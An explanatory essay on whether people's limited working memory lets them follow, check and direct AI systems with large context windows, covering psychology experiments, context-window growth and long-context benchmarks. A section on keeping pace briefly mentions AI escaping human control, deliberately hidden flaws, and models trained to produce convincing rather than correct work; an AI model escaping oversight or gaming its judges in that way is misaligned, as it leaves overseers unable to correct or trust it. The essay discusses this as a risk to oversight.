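# Can people with limited working memory keep pace with AI systems that hold far more in context?

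## Working memory, context windows and why the difference matters

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind and work on at once. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a rough counterpart in the context window, which is the largest number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model can take into account at once. A person can hold a handful of items in working memory, while the context windows of the leading models can hold several books. People now give these systems long and complicated work, so the gap raises the practical question of whether a person can still understand, check or direct them.

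Comparing the sizes of working memory and context windows isn't enough to tell whether people can keep pace with AI systems. Psychologists measure working memory in chunks, which can't be converted into the tokens engineers use to measure context windows. A person or an AI system can also have room for information without making use of it.

### Memory in people

A person adding 47 and 38 in their head uses working memory to keep both numbers in mind, add the 7 and the 8 to get 15, and hold on to the 5 and the carried 1 while adding the tens. A question at the wrong moment can make them lose track of all of it. Long-term memory is the far larger store of things a person has learned and can recall, such as the way to work or the name of a primary-school teacher. The sum uses long-term memory too, since most adults remember that 7 plus 8 is 15 instead of working it out.

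The term "working memory" comes from computing. In the late 1950s, researchers who wrote programs to imitate human problem-solving gave them a "working memory" that did the job of random access memory (RAM), the fast store where a computer keeps the data it is currently using. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram brought the idea into psychology in 1960. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch showed that a single store could not account for every kind of temporary memory. They proposed a controlling part that directs attention, with one subordinate store for the sounds of language and another for images and positions. Nelson Cowan has since treated working memory as the currently active part of long-term memory, with a narrow focus of attention inside it. Psychologists agree that working memory is tightly limited, but they still disagree about how it works and whether the limit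 is a number of slots or a resource that all the items share.

Many psychologists count the contents of working memory in chunks. A chunk is a unit that memory treats as one item, and its size depends on who is remembering. The digits 1 4 0 7 1 7 8 9 are eight items to most people, but one item to someone who recognizes the date of the storming of the Bastille. Cowan estimates that young adults can hold about four chunks. An expert can hold much more meaning in mind than a beginner without holding more chunks, because each chunk is linked to a large body of related knowledge in long-term memory.

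### Tokens and the context window

A token is the piece of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Tokens follow spelling more than meaning, so the word "red" can become a different token when it is capitalized or has a space in front of it. Tokens also don't grow with knowledge, as the chunks in a person's working memory do.

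A context window is all the text a model can refer to while producing a response, including the response itself, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. If a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice the landlord must give, the window holds the lease, the question, any earlier messages and the answer as it appears. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which is about 750,000 English words. That is around three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, or eight novels of average length, according to Google's *Long context*.

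A model also has something like long-term memory. Training leaves a great deal of general knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anthropic calls this parametric memory. A model can name the capital of Peru from its weights, but it can give the notice period in a particular lease only if that information is in its context. Reading the lease does not change the weights, so the model starts a new conversation without it. Developers get round this by having the model write notes, which the software inserts at the start of later conversations. When a conversation nearly fills the window, the software can also ask the model for a summary and replace the original text with it, though this may lose details. Once the work outgrows the window, a model therefore depends on notes as a person does, with the same risk that the notes recorded the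 wrong things.

Within the window, access to earlier text works quite differently from human recall. Most large language models are transformers, a design built around an operation called attention. The model first turns every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes three new vectors from each token's current one: a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). To update the token at position i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token j up to and including i, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

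w(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The token then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so tokens with a high score contribute most. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different queries and keys, and later layers work on vectors that already contain information from elsewhere in the text. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the context and starts again.

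Each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. If page 2 of the lease defines "the Premises" and page 90 uses the phrase, the model can draw directly on the definition when it processes page 90, while a human reader would have to remember it or turn back. For n tokens, this takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, which is 55 for ten tokens and about 500 billion for a million. A standard transformer repeats these comparisons many times in every layer, though engineers have found ways to reduce the work. The model may still give the right passage too little weight, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

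The same guide describes the window as a "working memory" for the model, while Google likens it to short-term memory. Some psychologists distinguish the two, using "short-term memory" for only keeping information and "working memory" for also doing something with it. By that distinction, Google's comparison seems to fit the window itself better, since the model's layers do the processing. Neither comparison is very close, because people tend to lose new items from working memory within seconds unless they rehearse them, whereas text in a context window stays there word for word until the software removes it.

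### Bostrom's argument and a reply

In *Superintelligence* (2014), published before language models with long context windows existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. Storage capacity is fourth, after the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them and their number. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

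Bostrom writes that human working memory holds no more than about four or five chunks. He rightly says it would be "misleading" to compare this directly with a computer's RAM. RAM keeps data whether or not any program is using them, and its size in bytes doesn't show how many thoughts a machine could consider together. Bostrom does claim that better hardware makes larger working memories possible for digital minds, and that such minds might intuitively grasp some complex relationships that people can work out only by "plodding calculation".

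Bostrom does not explain why a larger working memory would help intuition, but he probably means that it would let people grasp more complex relationships at once. Most people can see how a journey's distance depends on speed and time. With ten quantities that all affect one another, they have to work through a few at a time, writing down intermediate results, and they never see the whole relationship at once. Another item on Bostrom's list supports this explanation. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain would therefore have little time to retrieve the parts of a sudden insight one by one, and most of them would have to be active already.

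The reply came from an online reading group that Katja Grace, a researcher who works on the future of AI, ran on the discussion forum LessWrong. Her post on this chapter is dated 14 October 2014. A commenter beneath it asked why the machine advantage should be so clear. The commenter was probably Grace herself, since she had told readers to look there for some of her own thoughts. If working memory is like a sheet of paper to write on, the commenter argued, people more or less have that already, though it could be better integrated with their thinking. If it means ideas that the mind actively juggles, the commenter saw no additional reason why machines should do a lot better, and did not understand why human working memory is so small.

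One participant objected that a computer's equivalent of paper is faster by many orders of magnitude. An ordinary machine of the time could keep a library's worth of text in RAM and read or overwrite all of it within seconds. Speed matters because a notebook that takes a week to reread helps much less than one that takes a moment.

Another participant asked how much work it would take to juggle items in working memory. The work grows as n² if the mind compares every item with every other, but as n! (the product of all whole numbers up to n) if it tries every ordering of the items against the variables in a rule. Going from five items to nine raises n² from 25 to 81, but it raises n! from 120 to 362,880, about three thousand times as much. If the mind does try every ordering, a small working memory would be a sensible way to limit the work, whatever the mind is made of.

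Transformers have since partly addressed this by comparing items in pairs, on a far larger scale than any person can manage. The computation grows with the square of the number of items, and developers handle it with hardware. That counts in Bostrom's favour. But a model that can compare a thousand facts in pairs may not be able to treat them all as parts of one relation, which is harder. Successive layers can build up larger combinations, but how well they do so needs to be tested.

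The exchange depends on the difference between storage and integration. Storage is keeping information available, whether or not anyone uses it. Integration is combining several pieces of information in one step of reasoning. For a patient on eight medicines, remembering them is a storage problem, and a list on the fridge solves it completely. Working out whether they react badly together requires integration. A pharmacist can look up the 28 possible pairs one at a time, without ever having more than two names in mind. But some reactions might need three or more of the medicines together. There are 219 such combinations, and a search through the pairs would miss all of them. Paper helps with integration only when the problem can be split into pieces small enough for a person to handle, and even then the work takes longer.

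Some problems may not be divisible into parts that people can work on separately. *Draft/WIP*, a forum post on working memory as a bottleneck in intellectual progress, proposes the working hypothesis that people can form a new concept only if they can hold all its component concepts in mind at once. It suggests that writing on a whiteboard extends this limit "somewhat", but that some ideas would remain out of reach even for the most capable people in a field. The post leaves open where the practical limits lie. The history of science gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis, since people keep learning to treat difficult combinations of concepts as single ideas, as students now do with "acceleration".

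Philosophers have also questioned whether storage and integration should both be called working memory. In *Working memory is not a natural kind and cannot explain central cognition*, Gomez-Lavin (2020) argued that the maintenance and manipulation of information, which theories of working memory tie together, have no single basis in the brain. If that is right, a single figure for the size of working memory is a doubtful measure even of people, and any comparison with machines needs at least two figures, one for how much each side can keep available and one for how much each can combine.

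### What it could mean to keep pace

A person might keep pace with an AI system by following every step of its reasoning, by checking its result, or by setting its aims and limits. These tasks make very different demands on memory.

Following an argument means understanding each step and why it leads to the next, as a student does with a worked solution. Readers can keep earlier results in notes, but at each step they must still keep in mind all the facts it uses. They can therefore follow a thousand small steps, though slowly, while a single step that depends on thirty facts at once may be too much for anyone, however good their notes.

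Checking a result can be far easier than following the reasoning behind it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a person with a pencil can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 does, without knowing how the numbers were found. Many results can't be checked this way. If an AI system recommends one of two cancer treatments for a patient, the outcome may take years to appear and will never show what the other treatment would have done. A doctor who wants to check the recommendation today has to follow the reasons for it.

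Setting aims and limits requires the least working memory. A couple who commission a house can set the budget, ask for an entrance without steps and forbid the builder to cut down the old oak without understanding the structural calculations. They mainly need to be clear about what they want, but they also need some ability to check, since a budget won't protect them if they can't read the bills.

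Losing any of these abilities would add to the risk from powerful AI. One long-standing worry is that AI systems could reach superhuman intelligence and eventually escape human control. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats it as plausible that such systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. If that happened within days, a check that took a month would come too late. If people cannot follow the reasoning, they may miss a dangerous plan before it is carried out, and they may be unable to find the cause of an accident. If they cannot check results, they may build on work with a hidden flaw, whether accidental or deliberate. Developers also train models partly on human judgments of their output, so judges who cannot tell correct work from convincing work will end up rewarding the convincing kind. Losing the power to set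 aims and limits would be worse, because even someone who saw the danger would have no means of stopping the system.

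## What laboratory tests show about the limits of human working memory

The popular claim that the mind can hold seven things at once comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), a review of experiments in which the number seven kept appearing. Miller did not think a single limit explained them all. A lower estimate of about four chunks comes from experiments that made it harder for people to use memory tricks. Both numbers describe how much people can store. Far fewer experiments have measured how well people can integrate information, though this matters more for following an AI system's argument.

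### Two limits behind Miller's seven

Some of Miller's sevens came from tests of how well people tell things apart. Pollack played people one tone at a time and asked them to say which tone in a set it was. They made no mistakes with two or three tones, but many with five or more. Miller measured the results in bits, where n bits can pick out one of 2^n equally likely possibilities. However many tones Pollack used, the answers conveyed only about 2.5 bits, enough to sort the tones into about six groups. People could sort the saltiness of water into about four groups and the position of a pointer on a line into between 10 and 15. For tones that differed in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and location, the number of groups rose to about 150.

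Memory span is the longest list that a person can repeat after hearing it once. Miller first guessed that it would also be a fixed number of bits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so a span of seven digits holds about 23. A word picked at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so if Miller's guess were right, people would be able to repeat only two or three such words. In Hayes's experiment, people repeated about five words, or 50 bits, and about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. The information they remembered varied more than fivefold, while the number of items varied less than twofold. Miller concluded that memory span depends on the number of chunks and hardly at all on what each one contains. He thought the similar figures in the two kinds of test were probably a coincidence.

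People can therefore remember more by making the chunks bigger. The sequence 101000100111001110, for example, has 18 binary digits, far too many for most people to repeat. Someone who has learned to read each group of three as a number from 0 to 7 can remember it as 5 0 4 7 1 6. Sidney Smith drilled himself in several codes of this kind until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. He could already repeat 12 digits from 0 to 7, so his memory for ordinary items did not need to grow, but the translation had to become almost automatic. Volunteers who had studied a code for only five or ten minutes gained less than the arithmetic predicted, apparently because they lost part of the next group while translating the last one.

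### How Cowan got from seven to four

People who hear seven digits usually repeat them silently and group them into chunks, so memory span measures these strategies as well as storage. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2000), Cowan therefore reviewed experiments that made these strategies harder to use.

One way to test the limit is to show people more letters than they can take in at a glance. Sperling flashed 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could write down about four of them, and the number stayed near four when he changed the size and layout of the display. If a tone just after the flash told them which row to report, they could give most or all of that row. They couldn't know beforehand which row it would be, so for a moment they had access to far more than four letters. When the tone came a second late, they managed only 1.3 letters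 of the row, or about four for the whole display.

A second way is to have people repeat a word such as "the" while they listen to a list, so that they cannot rehearse it. Cowan drew 17 estimates from nine suitable studies. All but one fell between three and five items, and the other was 2.4. In an experiment by Cowan's group, people played a rhyming game on a screen while ignoring digits in their headphones. Occasionally the game disappeared and they had to report the most recent digits. Adults got about 3.5 digits in the right positions, whether the list was short or long. They got 5.4 when they had been paying attention to the digits.

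The estimates agree well partly because of how Cowan chose the studies. He left out nonsense words, words of several syllables and lists read out in groups, because in those cases an item might not be one chunk. His reasons are sensible, but few of the original researchers had checked what their volunteers treated as a chunk, so he had to infer it from the test conditions. Some results still fell below three. One study found a limit of two for proverbs, and another found 2.7 for parts of Chinese characters that have no familiar spoken names. Cowan suggests explanations for both and says that the low figures need more research. Three to five chunks is still the usual estimate, and the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, an account of a meeting in November 2024, repeats it.

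When a list gets too long, people often lose the connections between items and their places. In the headphone experiment, adults named more than 90% of the digits correctly if the researchers ignored the order, although lucky guesses inflate that figure. Oberauer (2019) tested this more directly in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*. People saw lists of words and then had to recall a particular one. They made more mistakes as the lists grew, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which went where. A nurse with the same trouble would remember all the medicines and doses on a ward but give a patient the wrong dose.

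### How many variables people can combine

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain came closest to measuring integration directly. They asked people to interpret statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others.

An interaction between two variables is easy enough to grasp. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 8 and frozen chocolate cake 6, but fresh carrot cake 9 and frozen carrot cake 4. They prefer fresh cake by 2 points if it is chocolate and by 5 if it is carrot. The size of the interaction is a difference between differences:

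(9 − 4) − (8 − 6) = 3

A third variable could be whether the cake has icing. There is a three-way interaction if the difference between differences, which was 3 above, is not the same for iced and plain cakes, so the reader has to compare two of these values. Each further variable adds another level of comparison. The number of bars in the graph also doubles with each variable, from 4 with two variables to 8, 16 and 32 with three, four and five.

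The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with such data. They saw bar graphs of invented results and had to complete sentences describing them, for instance by choosing whether a preference increased or decreased from one kind of cake to another. To separate the number of interacting variables from the amount of material, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions. Each condition used eight bars. They also compared one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions.

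Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment. One participant said, "I kept losing information." Another said that everything had fallen apart and they had to go back. The participants read graphs for a living and were given the graph, so a better memory for the bars would probably not have helped.

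A study of thirty people solving one kind of puzzle is limited evidence for a general law, but research on children fits the same pattern. Most two-year-olds can relate two things in a single decision and most five-year-olds can relate three, compared with four for young adults, according to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*. People also seem to handle four things comfortably when the relations are simple. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, asked 220 students to put letters in order from clues such as "G is greater than K", without making notes. The students averaged 9.7 out of 10 with three letters and 9.5 with four.

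The collapse at five variables shows a limit on how much people can take in at once, but they can work out more than that step by step. With the heights of all 32 bars written down, a patient person could subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number was left. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. The result is the size of the five-way interaction, though the person might still not grasp what it meant. Mathematicians also use algebra to work with spaces of five or more dimensions, so Halford went too far when he said, in a statement from the University of Queensland (2005), that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world.

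His warning about work is more convincing. Someone with too many variables to consider may stop, or may switch to an easier version of the task that omits some of them and make the wrong decision without noticing. The danger is greatest under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances. A supervisor could make the same mistake with an AI system's plan by checking each part but not how the parts affect one another.

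Many complicated jobs don't reach this limit. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, a paper on measuring the difficulty of complex problems, points out that a person controlling a system with many variables usually decides how to set each one in turn. The load on working memory therefore depends on how many variables the person has to consider together for one decision, rather than on the total number in the system.

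### How experts get round the limit

Chess masters can look at a position from a real game for five seconds and rebuild most of it from memory, while beginners manage only a few pieces. In tests by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, and in later versions of them, masters lost nearly all their advantage when the pieces were placed at random, which is evidence against the idea that they have better memories in general. Later work found that masters keep a slight edge on random boards, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

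In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tried to identify the chunks. They had three players, from a master to a novice, rebuild positions from memory and also copy positions that stayed in plain view. They treated long pauses in the first task and new glances at the board in the second as boundaries between chunks. They proposed that a master has an ordinary working memory but fills it with larger patterns. A castled king with the rook, bishop and pawns around it can be one item to a master and six to a beginner. The experiment was tiny and the master was out of practice, but later studies broadly supported the idea. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon found that experts had larger chunks than other players, but no more of them. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 patterns. These patterns are quite specific, since masters remember less of a position when researchers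 show its mirror image.

An American student known as S.F. is an extreme case of trained memory. He began with a normal span of about seven digits, and K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that he could repeat about 80 after some 230 hours of practice over 20 months. S.F. was a keen runner, and he remembered groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, nearly a record for the mile. He then arranged these groups into larger ones. When the researchers gave him letters instead, his span dropped back to about six, so the practice had not increased his working memory.

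Chunking doesn't fully explain such feats. Skilled chess players who did other work for half a minute before rebuilding a board forgot little of it, though the distraction should have wiped out a position held only in working memory. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts learn to store new information quickly in long-term memory, in an organized form, and keep only a few cues to it active, a process they called long-term working memory. Cowan illustrates a similar process with a shopper who has no written list but remembers that there were three fruits and that the apples and bananas are already in the basket, and uses that to recall the third. Most people rely on something like this when they read, which is why they don't have to restart a novel after a phone call. The process works only when people know enough to organize what they are taking in.

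Chunking also has a drawback. Speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can treat it as one thing, the position of a needle on a dial. *Planning Following Stroke*, which uses Halford's theory to measure the difficulty of tasks, notes that a person who does this temporarily loses access to the relation. The needle is enough for keeping to the speed limit, but to work out how the speed would change if the same journey took twice as long, the driver has to unpack the chunk into distance and time.

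The same thing happens when people read programs. This one goes through a list of temperatures:

```
best = 0
for t in temps:
    if t > best:
        best = t
print(best)
```

Suppose the list is 3, 7, 5. A novice has to go through the program line by line. `best` starts at 0. The first temperature, 3, is greater than 0, so `best` becomes 3. The next is 7, so `best` becomes 7. The last, 5, is not greater than 7, so nothing changes and the program prints 7. At each step the novice already has to hold about four things in mind: the value of `best`, the current temperature, their place in the list and what the `if` line does with them. If they forget one, they have to start again. At the end they may still not see what the program is for.

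An experienced programmer sees at a glance that the loop finds the highest temperature and can hold it in mind as one chunk, which leaves room to think about the rest of the software. But for a week in January with temperatures of −4, −9 and −2, the program wrongly prints 0, because none of them is greater than the starting value of 0. To notice this bug by reading the code, the programmer has to break the chunk into its lines and work out how the first affects the third. A novice who happened to try those numbers would find the bug right away. Experts can review far more AI-written code than beginners can, but they can make this kind of mistake when code looks familiar and is slightly wrong.

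### Why there is a limit, and whether anyone can raise it

Psychologists have three main explanations for the limit, and each suggests a different way to raise it. One is decay. If memories fade within seconds unless a person refreshes them, capacity is the number of items the person can refresh before the first one fades. If a memory lasts T seconds and each item takes t seconds to refresh, that number is about T/t. In two seconds of inner speech, a person could refresh about seven words at 0.3 seconds each but only four at half a second. Refreshing twice as fast should then double capacity. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, noted that this idea had been around for over 40 years without a conclusive test, and set out to provide one.

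Another explanation is interference, in which items in memory garble one another, especially when they are alike. The remedy would be to make the items more distinct, for instance by presenting some as pictures and some as words. That might help someone designing a control room, but it would help less with thirty nearly identical log entries.

The remaining explanation is that attention itself is limited. In one version, which *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* calls the "slots" theory, people hold about four items precisely and lose the rest. In the "resource" theory, they can hold any number of items but remember each one less precisely as the number grows. A supervisor would miss some facts altogether if the slots theory were right, and would misremember many facts slightly if the resource theory were. Larger chunks help under either theory. So does removing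 distractions, since people with low capacity are often poor at ignoring irrelevant information, as *Selective attention on representations in working memory* points out.

The evidence has not settled what causes the limit. Decay and interference are very hard to tell apart because other thoughts and sights intervene as time passes, and *K-clique percolation in free association networks* finds none of the three explanations fully satisfactory. Cowan places the limit in the focus of attention. That is a reasonable guess because the estimates for sounds and images are so similar, but it is also the explanation that offers the least hope of a simple remedy.

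The limit differs from person to person. In Cowan's headphone experiment, individual adults ranged from about two digits to almost six, with an average of 3.5. First-grade children averaged 2.3 and fourth-graders 3.0. People with higher capacity also tend to reason better, according to *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*, so a team could choose its supervisors partly by such tests. But even the best scores are only two or three items above the average.

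Working memory training has mostly improved people's performance on the trained tasks and others like them. A common exercise is the n-back task, in which a person sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item n places earlier. A 2016 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Trainees improved on tasks similar to those they had practised, but they showed no reliable gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic over people who had spent the time on some other activity. A smaller meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues in 2015 found that n-back training raised scores on reasoning tests by the equivalent of three or four IQ points. Critics replied that much of the gain came from studies in which the comparison group did nothing, so motivation and expectations could have played a part. Even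 if Au and colleagues are right, the gain is small for weeks of practice.

A short warm-up may help. Du and Sun found that completing far-fetched analogies, such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to what?", helped students combine relations afterwards, including when they were learning about statistical interactions. The exercise seems to work by making people look for relations and by reducing the load of the next task, not by increasing working memory capacity.

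Electrical stimulation of the brain has produced some striking memory gains, mainly in people whose memory has declined. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues passed weak alternating currents through the scalps of people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day on four days. Slow-rhythm currents over the parietal lobe helped them remember more words from the end of a list, which the researchers took as a sign of better working memory, and the benefit lasted at least a month. Results in healthy younger adults are much less encouraging. In 2015 Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter pooled studies of single sessions with a steady current and found no reliable effect on working memory or other mental abilities.

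Implants are at an earlier stage. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. The researchers recorded the patterns of activity that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns while the patients looked at new images. The patients recognized the images about a third better than before. This is a real improvement in storage, but many of the patients had poor memories to begin with, and the task was to pick out one image from a few others after a short delay. Most other implants carry signals out of the brain so that paralysed people can move a cursor or speak. Helping a healthy person with Halford's five-way interactions would require a quite different device, and nobody yet knows which brain activity it would have to change.

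## What benchmarks show about how much AI systems hold and use

Training and brain stimulation have done little to raise the limit on human working memory, but in the last nine years engineers have made the context windows of the leading language models about two thousand times larger. These models can now find a passage almost anywhere in a million tokens. It is less clear how well they combine many scattered facts, because most tests of that ability use shorter texts or older models.

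### How context windows grew

In 2017 the original transformer took in 512 tokens, about a page of English, according to the timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026). The table lists some later models.

| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 2017 | 512 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1,024 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4,096 to 8,192 |
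| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 100,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 10,000,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 2,000,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 |
| Gemini 4 models | 2026 | 1,000,000 |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The price-comparison site CloudPrice lists a million tokens for each of the four Gemini 4 models. OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists limits of 922,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for output, which add up to the model's full window.

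Most of the growth in context windows came in the 15 months after ChatGPT's release, when the largest window grew more than a hundredfold, to the million tokens of Gemini 1.5. That was the longest window of any large foundation model at the time (Gartenberg, 2024, *What is a long context window?*). Nearly three years later, a million is still the usual size at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eliav fits a smooth curve to the growth and concludes that windows double about every 14 months. But the curve starts at 512 tokens and grows by a factor of e^0.59 a year, so after nine years it reaches only about 104,000, a twentieth of the two million that Eliav gives for 2026.

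Several software changes made the burst possible. A simple attention program stores a score for every pair of tokens. A million tokens require 500 billion scores, more than a graphics chip can hold. FlashAttention instead works through the pairs in small blocks and keeps only running totals. It makes as many comparisons, but its memory use grows with the length of the text rather than the square of the length. Another method, rotary position embedding, marks each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, which helps models handle texts longer than those they were trained on.

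The comparisons still cost money. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for its latest public model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, so a question about a full window costs about $8 the first time. The software can cache the keys and values from that first reading. Reading them back costs 20 cents per million tokens, so further questions about the same documents are much cheaper.

### How much of the window models use reliably

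A model that accepts a million tokens may still fail to use some of them. Its effective context is the part of the context window it uses reliably on a given task. The same model can have a long effective context for finding a sentence and a much shorter one for reasoning.

The simplest test is called "needle in a haystack". The tester puts one sentence, such as "The spare key is under the blue flowerpot", into a long text about something else and asks where the spare key is. The tester repeats this with the sentence at different depths and with texts of different lengths. Google reports that its Gemini models have a retrieval rate of more than 99%, and that even the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored above 99.8% on a video of a million tokens.

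Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models from 2023 were most accurate when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the text, and that accuracy dropped by more than 30% when it was in the middle. Eliav attributes the drop to rotary position embedding, which tends to lower the attention score between tokens that are far apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models did well with passages at the beginning, which are even further from a question at the end.

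In 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models on inputs of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens, and all of them performed worse as the input grew. Eliav points out that Chroma benefits if long contexts look unreliable, because it sells software that picks out relevant passages for a model to read. Eliav still accepts the result because it agrees with Liu's, and estimates that the leading models in early 2026 have an effective context of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens.

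That estimate is already out of date for finding information in a long text. A single needle is easy to find because it stands out from the surrounding text and often shares words with the question. The MRCR test removes both advantages. The model reads a very long conversation in which the user makes the same request eight times among many others, such as for a poem about the sea, and gets a different poem each time. It then has to reproduce a particular one, such as the fifth. All eight match the question equally well, so the model has to use their order to pick the right one. Oberauer found that people lose this kind of information early when a list gets too long.

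In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 92% on MRCR conversations of 256,000 tokens but 76% to 78% at a million, according to the news site Aigazine. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from about 45% to less than 25%. Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on longer ones of up to a million. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% and 96.3%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI might have solved a long-standing problem.

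Combining facts is harder to test. Suppose an auditor asks whether any of a company's suppliers belongs to a director's family. An invoice names the supplier, a business register names its owner, and a wedding notice in the staff newsletter shows that the owner is married to a director. The newsletter doesn't mention the supplier, so the model needs the owner's name from the register to connect the two. Researchers call this a multi-hop question. Small errors also add up when a question depends on many facts. If a model finds each fact 99% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all of ten facts about 90% of the time, but all of a hundred facts only about 37% of the time.

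Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, gave five models 200 multi-hop questions, ten times each, with varying amounts of irrelevant text. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 85% right without irrelevant text. Its accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of irrelevant text, so it would lose about 15 points if half the prompt were irrelevant. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each scored zero out of 2,000 even without irrelevant text. These scores are suspicious, since weak models usually get a few such questions right by luck, and strict marking may be partly to blame. If the scores are sound, these two models could not combine the facts even when a short text contained all of them, so a larger context window would not have helped.

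Adapala also cites a study of 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did 39% worse over several turns than in a single turn. This test resembles ordinary use more closely than finding a hidden sentence does, since people tend to explain what they want bit by bit. OpenAI also reports that earlier models sometimes treated a user's correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra does so less.

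The models in Adapala's study are all far weaker than current ones, so its figures can't be applied to them. Many newer tests of reasoning over long texts do not fill the context window. The documents in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis are 10,000 to 100,000 tokens long, according to Bench AI's *Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning*. That is at most a tenth of what the leading models accept, so a perfect score would not show that a model can reason equally well over a full window.

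### How agents work beyond the window

An agent is an AI system that does a task by taking actions, such as searching files or running programs, and reading the results. A long job can fill even a million-token context, especially if it involves large files. The agent then has to abandon the task or compact the context into a summary, as *Building an internal agent* explains.

A summary of a debugging session may leave out why a fix failed, and the agent may then try it again. The problem grows on long jobs because later summaries are partly summaries of earlier ones. If each summary kept 90% of the important details, about a third would remain after ten rounds. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next. According to OpenAI, it can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes left out.

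*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides agent memory into three operations: formation, evolution and retrieval.

M′ = F(M, φ)

M″ = E(M′)

m = R(M″, o, Q)

M is the stored memory, φ is what the agent has just produced or found out, o is what it currently sees, Q is the task, and m is the text that goes back into the context window. Suppose an agent is investigating why some invoices are wrong. It runs a test, and F reduces thousands of lines of output to the note "totals are wrong for orders in euros". A later test shows the same error with Swiss francs, and E merges the two notes into "totals are wrong for foreign currencies". The next day the agent opens the file that handles exchange rates, and R finds the note and puts it in the context.

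If F had recorded only that some totals were wrong, the agent would have lost the clue about currencies. E could also merge notes about two different bugs, and R could miss a note because the note and the task use different words. Each of these errors would leave the model working from the wrong material, even though its reasoning is sound.

Good memory software can greatly improve a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player must work out by trial and error. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with OpenAI's own software, which saves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. With the benchmark's standard software, the model scored 62.7% and cost more to run, according to Willison.

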